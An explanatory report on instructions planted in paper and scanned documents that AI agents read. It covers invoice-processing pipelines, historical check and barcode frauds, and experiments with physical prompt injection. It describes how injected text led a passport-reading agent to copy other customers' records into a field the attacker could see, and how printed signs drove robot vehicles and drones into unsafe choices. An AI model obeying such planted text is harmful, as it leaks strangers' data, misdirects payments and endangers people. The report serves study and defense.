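# Instructions planted in paper documents that AI systems read

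## How does writing on paper become an instruction to an AI agent?

A planted instruction is text that someone puts into a document so that an AI system will read it and act on it. It is one form of prompt injection, an attack in which a language model (an AI system that works by continuing the text it receives) takes in material as data but follows it as a command. The company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022, as Rijo recounts in *Explaining prompt injection* (2026), and the independent researcher Simon Willison named it prompt injection that September. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and five co-authors showed that an attacker could place the instruction in content the system would later fetch for someone else, without typing anything into the system. A letter becomes such content once an office scans its mail and passes it to a model.

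### One invoice, from the scanner to the accounts

Suppose a repair firm mails a one-page invoice for $1,480 to a company whose accounts office uses an AI agent, a model that can operate tools such as an accounting program. A scanner turns the page into a grid of pixels. This step, called capture, limits every later step. Oracle's *Image Processing*, part of the documentation for a banking document system, recommends 300 dots per inch and warns that scans below 200 give unclear results. Software then straightens the page if it is crooked, crops the background and smooths out small specks.

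In one common design, optical character recognition (OCR) converts the picture into characters. According to *Using Tesseract*, San Diego State University's guide to one OCR program, the program reduces a color or gray image to pure black and white, cleans it, and extracts the outlines of the printed characters. Pale gray print therefore either vanishes or comes out as dark as the rest. A language model then receives the resulting text, without the picture, along with the office's task, such as listing the supplier, the amount and the due date.

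In the other design, a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, reads an image of the page directly. It divides the image into small squares and converts them into visual tokens, which it processes together with the text tokens (words and pieces of words) of the written task. The squares measure 28 by 28 pixels in Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, and 32 by 32 in many OpenAI models. Google's *Vision understanding* describes a further step that averages each block of nine neighboring squares into one token.

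Providers cap the number of tokens per image and shrink pages that exceed the cap, so fine print that one system can read may be illegible to another. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch. On models with the standard limit, the page shrinks from 1,075 × 1,520 pixels to 924 × 1,307, or about 112 dots per inch. At that size, 10-point type is about 15 pixels tall and 3-point type is less than 5. Newer Claude models allow about three times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps an ordinary scan at 300 dots per inch at full size by default, but its "low" setting shrinks the whole page into 512 × 512 pixels.

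The choice of design also affects ordinary accuracy. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (Berghaus, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on three sets of invoices and receipts, giving them either the page image or text from a conversion tool. On 350 scanned invoices, the best model got 92.71% of the fields exactly right from the image, while the best score from converted text was 64.03%. On scanned receipts, the figures were 87.46% and 47.00%. The models date from 2025 and the conversion tools came from a single family, so the size of the gap may differ with other models or tools. The difference matters less to an attacker than to the office using the system, because both designs pass any legible writing on the page to the model, including planted instructions.

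For a PDF, Anthropic's *PDF support* and OpenAI's *File inputs* both describe sending the model an image of each page along with text extracted from the file. That text can come from a text layer, which is machine-readable text stored in the file alongside the page image. A person viewing the page may not see this text.

The model then fills in a set of fields. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) describes an extractor whose output must fit a schema, a declared list of fields such as the invoice number. This keeps a paragraph of prose out of the amount field, but it doesn't prevent a wrong amount, which also fits the schema.

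The last step is the tool call, in which the agent uses the extracted fields to act in another program. One example is the Payables Agent in Microsoft's accounting product, Business Central. A dispatcher program monitors a company mailbox and forwards vendors' attachments to the agent. According to the consultant's site DataHaven4Dynamics, an OCR service extracts the vendor's name, dates, totals and individual lines, and the agent prepares a draft purchase invoice. The agent acts under its own user identity, which leaves an audit trail. Microsoft says it stops for a person when it cannot identify a vendor or when a step is high-risk, such as creating a new vendor. If another company built an agent with fewer stops, the same invoice would go through more steps before anyone looked at it.

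### Why the model has no firm boundary between data and command

The office intends its task as an instruction and the invoice as data, but the model receives both in one sequence. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this step as F(p‖d), where the software joins the task p and the outside data d end to end and the model F processes the result. Whoever supplies d can include instructions in it. With a vision-language model, part of d consists of visual tokens, which enter the same sequence as the task.

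Older technologies had this problem and solved it by separating commands from data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the telephone network, which once carried voices and switching commands on the same channel, so a caller could whistle commands into the phone. In the 1980s a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Similarly, a parameterized query sends the command to the database engine separately from the user's input, so the engine can never run the input as a command.

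David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models do not separate instructions from data. A model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. The post calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper with privileges that an outsider can get it to misuse, and that no known fix makes safe.

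Developers label the parts of a prompt so that a model can distinguish its user's request from other text, such as the contents of a web page. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well these labels work. They trained probes, simple classifiers that work on a model's internal activity, to detect which role a passage was labeled with. When a passage's style contradicted its label, the probes mostly detected the role that the style suggested. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

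Training helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy, which teaches models to rank a developer's rules above a user's request, and both above third-party text. Rijo points out that this ranking is a preference and that the model still receives all the text in one stream. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

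*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no defense can stop every planted instruction in models that process instructions and data through shared internal representations with no enforced separation. The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed, and simple ones often fail. When Ye and colleagues hid a simple command in a web page that an agent had to summarize, most models obeyed in 0–2% of trials, and one model obeyed in 26%. A more elaborate version of the attack raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. An office that finds a low success rate for simple attacks therefore learns little about its risk from more elaborate ones.

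### Forgery, misreading and instruction

A dishonest sender could attack the $1,480 invoice in three quite different ways.

| Attack | What a person reads | What the software reads | Where the error arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | $7,480 | $7,480 | In the document, which is false |
| Adversarial example | $1,480 | $7,480 | In the reading |
| Planted instruction | $1,480 and a sentence for the software | The same | In what the agent does next |

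A forged invoice would deceive a clerk just as well as an AI system, and the way to catch it is to compare it with the purchase order or the supplier's own records.

Models sometimes misread documents that no one has tampered with. Berghaus and colleagues found that models confused the zeros in bank account numbers with the letters O and U. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to cause such an error on purpose. A clerk who compares the extracted amount with the sheet will find the error, although the sheet may look normal.

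A planted instruction can pass both of those checks, since the amount is true and the transcription is perfect. David C's post describes a candidate who adds hidden text to a CV, telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve the application. Every statement about the candidate's career could be accurate, but the candidate has used a document submitted for assessment to do part of the assessor's job.

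The three categories can overlap. A forger may add a planted instruction to keep the agent from running a check that would expose the false amount, and an attacker may print a sentence so that software can read it but a person is likely to miss it. The distinction still matters when interpreting the evidence, because transcribing print almost perfectly does not protect a system against a planted instruction and, if anything, makes the system more likely to receive it intact.

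### What disappears in the printer

Several reported cases of planted instructions depend on text that exists only in a file. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that a plaintiff in a US court hid commands in a filing in white 3-point type. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, describes ChatGPT reading and acting on text formatted as hidden in Microsoft Word. Trent's *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (2026) reports that fraudulent invoice emails in October 2026 contained text that people couldn't see but an email agent could read.

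Instructions hidden in a digital file or email ordinarily don't get onto paper. Printers use no ink for white letters, word processors normally leave hidden text out of the printout, and an email's invisible code isn't printed. Scanning the printed page creates a new file, and any text layer in that file comes from OCR of the visible marks.

A PDF's text layer can contain material that is not visible on the page and is lost in printing. For *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) prepared two PDFs of a school algebra quiz that looked identical on the page. Each showed five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second file also had additions in its text layer, including a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, received each file in a fresh session with the same neutral request for a complete worked answer sheet.

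Both assistants correctly solved the sixth problem when given the altered file, and neither produced a sixth answer when given the unaltered one. Both also noticed something odd. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the item was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not as instructions. The altered file contained other additions, but neither assistant complied with a request involving a cryptographic signature, reproduced a requested phrase from *The Shining*, or visibly answered a question about which model it was.

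Howard recorded one run per assistant and file, four answer sheets in all, and did not control how either product processed the PDF. This is enough to show that the behavior occurs, but not to estimate a failure rate. The assistants did not act on the additions that looked like orders to a machine, but they carried out the one that looked like part of the job. Screening documents only for commanding language would miss a case of this kind.

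If Howard had printed the altered quiz and scanned it back in, the sixth problem would have disappeared. An attack on paper has to consist of marks on the sheet that keep enough size and contrast for the software to read after printing, scanning, clean-up and resizing. A person who looked could usually read those marks too. There may be marginal exceptions. Park also shows images that appear blank to a person but contain text that a model can extract, though such faint contrast is harder to preserve through printing and scanning than on a screen.

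The protection comes from scanning, so it matters who made the file. Microsoft states that the Payables Agent processes only emails with PDF attachments. The PDF may be the office's own scan of a mailed invoice or a file whose contents, including the text layer, the supplier created. The two can look alike in the accounting system. Microsoft lets companies choose whether to open the monitored mailbox to vendors, and notes that if they don't, employees are the first to review the invoices for possible fraud.

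The sender of a paper document chooses the wording, the type, the position on the page and the number of sheets. The receiving office usually controls the scanner, its settings, the model and the wording of the task. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) assumes, as is common in research on these attacks, that the attacker fully knows the task and the prompt template but cannot change either. Someone sending a document by post will often know less. Microsoft keeps its agent's instructions in code that even the customer's staff cannot see, and Anthropic notes that customers cannot control the dimensions of the images its service makes from PDF pages. The sender also cannot set the agent's permissions. If the agent can only write drafts, a planted sentence that works produces a bad draft for a clerk to catch, but an agent that can release payments could send money because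 of the same sentence.

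## Have paper documents misdirected machines before?

In the late 1950s American banks began using machines to route checks and deposits, and thieves later exploited the part of the paper the machines read. Two such frauds are the nearest precedents for planted instructions. Court records document one in detail, but the other is known only from an anecdote.

### The line of print that sorting machines followed

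A check has to get from the bank where someone deposits it to the bank that will pay it. Clerks once sorted checks by eye, using numbers that the American Bankers Association had assigned to banks. In 1956 the association introduced magnetic ink character recognition (MICR), which uses a row of oddly shaped digits printed along the bottom of the check in ink that machines can read at high speed. The law professors Leary and Fry divide this line into three fields in *MICR Fraud* (1986). The first holds the routing number, which identifies the paying bank. The second holds the customer's account number and the check number, and the third holds the amount.

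The routing number has nine digits. The first four indicate a district of the Federal Reserve, the US central banking system, the next four indicate the bank, and the ninth is a check digit. The first eight digits are multiplied in turn by 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 1, 3 and 7, and the ninth is the digit that brings the sum of the results to a multiple of ten. For 03100001 the sum is 21 + 1 + 7 = 29, so the ninth digit is 1. This catches a misprinted digit but not a forger who copies another bank's routing number, because the copied number includes a valid check digit.

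The system was meant to process checks faster. The St. Louis Fed (1967), one of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks, reported that machines could process 60,000 properly encoded checks an hour. Other equipment handled the rest at about 1,500 an hour, and clerks were slower still. From September 1967, the Reserve Banks treated a check as an ordinary check only if it had a routing number in magnetic ink. According to the New York Fed, the number of checks the Reserve Banks handled rose from 4.6 billion in 1965 to 6.5 billion in 1969.

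Bankers also knew by 1967 that a person and a machine could take different directions from the same check, even without fraud. The St. Louis Fed described how some customers took a check printed with one bank's name, crossed out the name and wrote in another. A clerk would have understood the change, but the machine read the magnetic number of the crossed-out bank and sent the check there. The St. Louis Fed called these "scratched" checks the biggest headache for its computers.

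The amount field could go wrong in the same way. BankersOnline's *How Important is Proof and Transit?* describes a $100,000 check that came back to the First National Bank of Boston because the account it was drawn on held too little money. The bank attached a new strip, encoded it by mistake for $10,000 and sent it out again. This time the paying bank paid it, and the error cost First National $90,000.

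Having people inspect every check would have cost banks too much, so most checks went through without anyone looking at them. Leary and Fry cite 1980 figures from the Atlanta Fed in which checks for more than $2,048 made up just over 2% of all checks but about 77% of their total value. A bank that paid a million checks a day and inspected only those large ones would still have had some 20,000 to examine. Spending seven seconds on each, enough to catch only the crudest forgeries, would have taken about 40 hours of staff time a day.

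### Deposit slips in the lobby

Bank customers filled out a slip to deposit money. Checkbooks came with slips that had the customer's account number printed in magnetic ink, and banks left blank slips in their lobbies for everyone else. The sorting machines set aside slips without a magnetic number for clerks. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, if a slip had both a magnetic number and a handwritten one, the machines used only the magnetic number.

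The journalist Thomas Whiteside described a fraud based on this in the 1978 book *Computer Capers*, which Snopes quotes. A new customer took a stack of blank deposit slips from a bank, used a special typewriter to add the new customer's account number in magnetic ink, and put the slips back in the trays. Other customers saw an ordinary form with some digits along the bottom and filled in their details, but the computer credited their deposits to the new customer's account. The scheme came to light when those customers' checks began to bounce. By then the account had received a quarter of a million dollars, and the thief had withdrawn $100,000 and disappeared.

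Strother (1976) had published the story before Whiteside, in a magazine article on computer crime that placed it at a bank in Washington, D.C. In that version the thief needed no typewriter and left personalized slips of the kind the bank issued to its depositors. About $100,000 accumulated in three days. Neither writer names the bank or the thief, and the two accounts may describe one event, two events or a story circulating among people who worked on computer security.

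In his memoir *Catch Me If You Can*, Frank Abagnale claimed to have done the same thing and withdrawn $40,000. His account adds little evidence, because journalists have disputed much of the memoir and the edition that Snopes cites is from 1980, after both of the other accounts. He also describes a different method, filling in the account number with press-on numerals that matched the bank's typeface, and does not mention magnetic ink. A sorting machine could not have read ordinary numerals, so a clerk would have had to enter the number, and the fraud would have deceived a person rather than a machine.

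Better records might exist, but this kind of crime was poorly documented. Porter's 1974 newspaper article, *Criminals con the computer — and make millions*, reported on the work of Donn Parker, who collected cases of computer crime at the Stanford Research Institute. Parker had found that nearly all of them came to light by chance rather than through ordinary security and accounting controls. The article describes several bank thefts but not this one. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Computer Crime* report (1986) noted that information about fraud in electronic banking had so far come from newspaper accounts of famous incidents and from surveys that few banks answered.

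The deposit-slip fraud is consistent with how the machines worked, and bankers took the possibility seriously. In 2005, Burnett, a member of a bankers' online forum, described two precautions taken by a former employer (*Blank Deposit Slips in Lobby*). The bank made its lobby slips larger than the pre-encoded ones and printed them in color, so that a planted slip would stand out. Its tellers also compared the name on each deposited check with the name on the screen for the account number, which would work however the wrong number got onto the slip. These precautions don't prove that a theft took place, so the story is plausible but unconfirmed.

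### Checks sent to the wrong city

The other fraud exploited the delay between depositing a check and learning whether it was good. Banks paid about 99.5% of checks, so to save money they notified the depositor's bank only when they refused one. The depositor's bank held the money for a number of days and, if it heard nothing, assumed that the check had been paid. A thief who could delay a refusal notice until the hold ended could withdraw the money without needing a convincing signature or having to wash a check (remove the ink from a genuine one).

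A false routing number could produce the delay. Snopes' *Check and Double Check* quotes an example from Whiteside, who got it from an unnamed auditor. The checks were printed with the name of Chemical Bank in New York, but their magnetic numbers belonged to Bank of America in Los Angeles, so the Federal Reserve's machines sent them to California. The computer there found no matching account and rejected them. A clerk read the printed name, assumed a routing error and mailed them back to New York, where Chemical Bank's own sorting machine sent them to Los Angeles again. This continued until the checks were too frayed for the machines to read. By then the depositor had left with more than $1 million.

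Abagnale claimed to have invented this method too, but its use is much better documented. In his 1983 ruling in *Northpark National Bank v. Bankers Trust Co*, Judge Knapp described a $62,500 check that a customer deposited in Dallas on November 7, 1979. The face of the check named the "Bank of Detroit", which did not exist, and the routing number at the bottom belonged to Bankers Trust in New York. The Dallas bank held the money until November 20. The check went to New York, where Bankers Trust rejected it, and the New York Fed then forwarded it toward Detroit because of the printed name. The customer began withdrawing money on November 21. The Dallas bank learned in December that the check was worthless, and by then it had lost about $60,000.

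Knapp was deciding whether the lawsuit could proceed, so the ruling relies on what the Dallas bank alleged, and the parties later settled. Still, Knapp wrote that the method had become known as "MICR fraud" and that lawsuits over about $2 million of such fraud were in their early stages. Knapp later told Leary about trying five criminal cases that involved the same scheme.

Leary also examined a photocopy of the check and found details that are not in the ruling. The false routing number was in ordinary ink, which no sorting machine could read. One of the first banks to handle the check put it in a transparent sleeve made for such cases and encoded the number on the sleeve in magnetic ink. The thief needed no special equipment because the bank itself had put the false number in a form its machines could read.

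People played an even larger part in a fraud at Union Trust, a bank in Baltimore. Judge Haight (1984) explained in *United States Fid. & Guar. Co. v. Fed. Reserve Bank* that a customer using the name Marvin Goldstein deposited a check for about $880,000 on May 6, 1980. The check named First Pennsylvania Bank in Philadelphia, but the routing number in ordinary print in the top right corner belonged to a bank in Albany, New York, and the number along the bottom matched no known bank. The check traveled for ten days before Union Trust learned that nobody would pay it. The bank had let Goldstein withdraw $755,000 the day before it found out.

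A second ruling, Haight's *United States Fid. & Guar. Co. v. Fed. Reserve Bank of New York* (1985), gives the details. Union Trust's machine rejected the check on the first day because the digits along the bottom were the wrong size and not in magnetic ink. Staff at Philadelphia National Bank then processed it by hand, followed the number in the corner, and sent it to Albany, although the bank named on its face was in their own city. Union Trust telephoned First Pennsylvania within days and learned that the account did not exist, but released the money anyway, which Haight called "commercially suicidal". Because the machine rejected the check and people misrouted it, the case is weak evidence about misled machines, but it does show that clerks who work alongside machines may come to trust the code over the words.

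A federal regulation encouraged Reserve Banks to follow the routing number, even one that contradicted the printed name, by not holding them responsible for the resulting delays. The practical reason was that printers made mistakes. Leary and Fry describe a Kansas bank that issued a customer a whole book of checks with the wrong number. Knapp reasoned that a banker who notices a mismatch has no cause for alarm if mismatches are usually innocent, but may have a duty to warn the depositor's bank if they usually indicate fraud. The ruling left open which was true, because neither side had shown how often each occurred. Similarly, an office that finds a strange sentence on an invoice needs to know how often such sentences are innocent and how often they indicate fraud before it can decide what the sentence means.

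The court cases make Whiteside's story believable in outline, but they don't confirm that the checks circled endlessly between New York and Los Angeles. In both cases the check took one detour before someone read the printed name and sent it on accordingly. For the checks in Whiteside's story to keep circling, Chemical Bank would have had to put them back into the machine each time they returned.

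### A ballot, a barcode and a banknote

In the 2010 Swedish election, voters could write in the name of a party by hand. One voter wrote a command to delete a database table. The command appeared in the published list of handwritten votes, as did a piece of web code, and some observers thought this was an attempt to sabotage the count. The command might have run if software had pasted the text into a database command, as badly written programs do.

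A former polling official objected that the text was unlikely to reach such a program. Officials used OCR only for votes with a pre-printed party name. At least two officials inspected each handwritten vote and copied any unrecognized name onto a separate sheet. The vote then went through further rounds of handling before someone entered it into a database. The former official doubted that the voter seriously meant to disrupt anything, and there is no sign that the command did any damage.

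However, manual entry is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A clerk who types a database command exactly as written enters it into the system just as a scanner would, much as the bank in the Northpark case passed on the false routing number. The published web code had round brackets where working code needs angle brackets, so either the voter or someone who transcribed it had made it harmless. If it was a transcriber, a more careful one might have left the code working.

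Barcodes are a clearer example, because researchers showed the whole attack working. Many barcode scanners connect to a computer as a keyboard, so a shop's software receives a product number as if a cashier had typed it. Several common types of barcode can also encode control keys, which people use for shortcuts. Tencent's *BadBarcode Vulnerability* describes how two of the Chinese company's researchers, Yang Yu and Hyperchem Ma, combined these features in 2015 to create barcodes that made the scanner send key combinations to the computer. These could open system windows and run programs. The researchers confirmed the weakness in 16 scanner models, each from a different manufacturer.

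Tencent called this a design flaw, since each feature is reasonable on its own and the danger comes from the combination. It proposed turning control keys off by default and letting only the host computer turn them on. The researchers contacted some manufacturers and found little interest, possibly because the problem affected the whole industry and no single company felt responsible. Their work shows that printed marks can make a computer run commands, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the method to steal.

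Many banknotes include a scattered pattern of five small circles that looks like decoration to people but is meant to prevent copying. Color copiers that recognize the pattern refuse to copy the page. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, identified it in 2002 and named it the EURion constellation, after the euro and Orion. These copiers can't check who printed the circles, so someone can also stop them from copying an ordinary letter by adding the pattern to it.

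### Fixed codes and open-ended language

In all of these cases except the ballot, the person and the machine relied on different marks on the same sheet. On a deposit slip, for example, customers ignored the digits at the bottom, which the machine read instead of their handwriting. A planted instruction on paper is slightly different, because a vision-language model reads everything on the page, including the parts meant for people. People may still fail to catch the instruction, either because nobody else reads the page or because someone who sees it takes it for a harmless stray sentence. The check frauds suggest that this is a realistic worry, since the false numbers were in plain view and dozens of bank employees could have compared them with the printed names.

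The machines also had no way to tell who had written the code. Magnetic ink showed that a number was in the right format, but banks took it as a sign that the number came from a bank. The role labels in a prompt have a similar weakness. Ye and colleagues found that models often go by a passage's style instead of its label.

The main difference is in what the marks can make a machine do. A routing number can only select a bank, and an account number on a deposit slip can only select an account. Each thief still had to withdraw the money in a separate step, which gave the bank some days to notice. The copier pattern has only one effect. Barcodes that imitate a keyboard are more dangerous because a keyboard controls nearly everything on a computer. A sentence addressed to an AI agent is like the barcode in that its possible effects depend on the agent's tools.

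Narrow codes are also easier to defend than ordinary language. A bank can compare a check's nine-digit routing number with a directory and with the name on the check, and a manufacturer can disable control keys without making a scanner worse at reading prices. No similar list of forbidden sentences exists for AI agents, and an agent that ignored all the language on an invoice could not process it.

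Older machines were in one respect easier to exploit than language models, because they were more predictable. A sorting machine treated the same number the same way every time, so a thief who had seen one check misrouted could expect the next to be misrouted too. An instruction that one language model follows may have no effect on another, or on the same model when the task is worded differently, and someone who mails a letter usually can't test it first.

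## Do AI systems obey instructions printed on paper?

The experiment closest to office work involved a passport. Banks must identify their customers, a duty they call "know your customer", and some use AI systems to read the identity documents customers send in. *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes how TrendAI, a branch of the security company Trend Micro, built a small system of that kind and attacked it. TrendAI (2026) says its researcher Sean Park presented the work at a conference in San Francisco in March 2026.

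### Strangers' records in a passport field

In TrendAI's system, a customer uploaded a picture of a passport to a web page, and an OCR program extracted the text and stored it. A language model agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, read this text but never received the picture. It picked out the name, date of birth, document number and other fields and wrote them into a database. The customer then saw the fields on a verification page and confirmed them.

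The field for the authority that issued the passport took free text, and nothing checked what the agent wrote there. The researchers added a passage to the passport image that looked like part of the bank's own procedure. After reading it, the agent looked up other customers' recent passport records and copied their details into the authority field of the attacker's record. The verification page then displayed them to the attacker. The passage named no tool, so the agent worked out for itself how to use the database.

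TrendAI blames the privilege gap, the difference between what the person submitting a document is allowed to do and what the agent reading it can do. The customer could upload a document and look at one record, while the agent could read and change every record in the database. The fixed list of fields didn't help, because a text field can hold a stranger's name and birth date as easily as the name of a passport office.

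The researchers then automatically generated 200 different passages and tried each on 13 models from the major AI companies, for a total of 2,600 runs. They recorded full and partial leaks but give no overall success rate. They say that most of the companies had at least one model that leaked something in response to at least one passage, which could be true whether a handful of the runs produced leaks or 2,000 did.

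TrendAI sells protection against attacks like this one, and it designed the system it attacked, including the agent's unrestricted access to the database. It acknowledges that whether a real bank's system would leak data depends on the bank's own permissions and checks. The passport was an image file that was never printed, so the test shows what an agent may do with words it finds in a document, but not whether it could still read those words after they were printed and photographed.

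The researchers could also test their text on the system they were attacking. In another experiment in the same report, they put text into a customer-support ticket to make an agent encrypt the email addresses of a company's customers. They tested seven versions on the running agent before the text worked reliably. Someone mailing a letter to a bank could test it only on an imitation of the bank's system.

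### Printed signs in front of robots

Most experiments with physically printed instructions come from robotics, where a robot's camera may pick up signs that its owner didn't put there. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed a small robot vehicle behind another one that blocked its way. A vision-language model used pictures from the rear vehicle's camera to decide whether that vehicle should stop or drive on. The researchers then attached a paper sign with an order to drive on, either to the vehicle in front or to something beside it. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download. The table gives the share of cases in which each model chose to drive on.

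| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

InternVL made the dangerous choice fairly often even without a sign, so the sign accounts for only about 25 to 37 percentage points of its failure rate, but it accounts for nearly all of GPT-4o's failures.

The paper's drone results come from digitally edited pictures and a flight simulator, not from printed signs. In the simulator, a drone choosing between a clear roof and one covered in debris always landed on the clear one. When the researchers added a sign to the debris-covered roof labeling it safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs.

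Burbano and colleagues used sample pictures to tune both the wording and the colors of their signs. Wording mattered more, but color still made a large difference in some tasks. In the landing task, GPT-4o followed the fully tuned signs in 72.8% of cases, but only 25.5% when the same kind of wording appeared in a plain style such as black on white. In a task about finding a police car, the plain style lowered the rate only from 92.0% to 86.5%. A planted instruction on an invoice would usually have to be plain, since colored lettering would look odd and many scanning systems discard color.

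Attackers also did better when they knew exactly what the camera would see. Signs tuned for one picture worked 84.4% of the time on that picture, but only 48.4% of the time on new pictures of the same kind of scene. Signs tuned for many pictures at once worked about equally well on those pictures (72.8%) and on new ones (71.4%). A sender who doesn't know an office's scanner settings could therefore still succeed with text that works under a range of conditions.

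Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assumed an attacker who knew the name of the system but not what its user would ask. They tested ten models in simulated streets and buildings, where the models answered questions, planned tasks and gave directions. The attack's highest success rate was 98%, and most rates were above 70%. The exception was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 16–35%. The researchers then had six of the models control a real vehicle and displayed the planted text on objects such as paper bags, books and posters. Success rates in their main physical test ranged from 80% to 98%.

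In these figures, a trial counted as a success if the model's answer contained the attacker's target word, so a model that only reported seeing a sign with that word would count as hijacked. The vehicle's ordinary commands also included words such as "stop", which an attacker might choose as a target, and the results tables include no trials without a sign to show how often models gave such words anyway. The true rate of hijacking could be lower than 98%, although quoting alone seems unlikely to explain rates that high on so many models.

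The text also had to be easy to read. The six models' rates were 81–99% with the sign one meter away, but only 5–36% at five meters. Blur from driving over uneven grass reduced the rates to 25–55%. Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint, which is true up to about 20 degrees, but at 60 degrees the rates were only 3–31%. Darkness made less difference, with rates of 55–97% at night.

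Ten volunteers rated how readable the text in the pictures was, from 1 to 5. They gave it a 2 at five meters, where the attack mostly failed, so people struggled at that distance too. They gave it a 3 at 60 degrees, which suggests that people could make out text at an angle where most of the models failed.

A scanner removes most of these obstacles because the page lies flat under even light at a fixed distance. The camera studies may therefore understate how reliably a model would read a planted sentence on a scanned page. They are a better guide to documents that customers photograph with a phone, perhaps at an angle and in poor light. Small type remains a problem for the attacker in both cases.

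### Photographs taken through smart glasses

In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models and found much lower rates. They printed short texts, placed them in real indoor settings, and took more than 200 photographs with Meta's smart glasses. They then asked twelve models questions about the photographs. Depending on the task, the text was meant to make a model refuse to describe the scene, give the wrong direction to an exit, describe stairs as flat ground, use a profane word, disparage a person, or describe an event negatively.

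The scoring was stricter than in the vehicle study. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged the answers using criteria for each task. For example, a wrong direction to the exit counted as a successful attack only if the tested model did not attribute it to the printed text. The table below gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before the researchers added a defense that blurs suspicious text. Meta makes the Llama models, and the Chinese company Alibaba makes the Qwen models. A number followed by B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

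| Model | 1 m away | 2.5 m away | Bright | Dim | From the front | At 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 29 | 48 | 39 | 44 | 41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 | 30 | 36 | 34 | 37 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 0 | 18 | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
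| Llama 4 Scout | 24 | 19 | 20 | 23 | 21 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 26 | 14 | 27 | 25 | 26 | 23 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 29 | 17 | 30 | 23 | 27 | 21 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 67 | 29 | 55 | 48 | 61 | 52 |

Greater distance lowered the average rate across the twelve models the most, from 27% at one meter to 13% at two and a half meters. Dim light lowered it only from 22% to 20%, and the oblique view from 22% to 19%. Rates varied more between models than between any of these conditions, ranging from 7% to 67% at one meter.

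The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 60% for real settings, but some of the paper's results are higher. The figures cover different selections of photographs. The table above combines all six tasks, so the hard ones lower the average. Li and colleagues also report each task separately, using only bright photographs taken within two meters. In those results, Qwen3-VL 235B failed 100% of the time on refusals, exit directions and stairs. Nearly all of the separate task rates are multiples of 1/26, so each is probably based on 26 photographs. The paper doesn't explain the 60% figure. The closest result is the same model's 61% on photographs taken from the front. The abstract's other maximum, 96%, is for digitally edited pictures.

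Some of the signs were in Chinese or German, and others were in fluorescent ink visible only under ultraviolet light. The main results give no separate success rate for fluorescent ink, so it can't be compared with ordinary print. Ling and colleagues provide better evidence on foreign languages. GPT-4o followed 95% of their English texts and 87–88% of those in Chinese, French and Spanish, while the slightly older GPT-4 Turbo followed 98% of the English texts but only 19–24% of the others. A planted sentence in a language that the office's staff can't read might therefore work well on one model and badly on another.

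A model may rarely follow printed instructions because it resists them or because it can't read them. Ling and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku did well because it was poor at reading text in pictures. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to mislead than InternVL because it read better. In the smart-glasses study, the largest Qwen model was far more vulnerable than the smallest. If poor reading protects a model, an office can't rely on that protection, because it needs a model that reads documents well. Asking each model to transcribe the sign as well as answer the question would help to separate the two explanations.

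### Following a command or believing a statement

In many of these experiments, the model might have obeyed the attacker's text as a command, or it might have believed a false statement and drawn a reasonable conclusion from it. The sign on the drone's roof was only a statement, and so was the sign that led a model in another of Burbano and colleagues' tests to identify a civilian car as belonging to the Santa Cruz police. A person might have believed either sign, which makes these cases more like forgery than like a planted instruction.

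The vehicle test is harder to classify. The sign was worded as an order. In its explanation, GPT-4o cited the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, then said the sign suggested it was safe to continue. If that explanation is accurate, the model treated the order as evidence about the road rather than as a command to obey. The explanation is only weak support for this, because a model's explanation does not always match what produced its answer.

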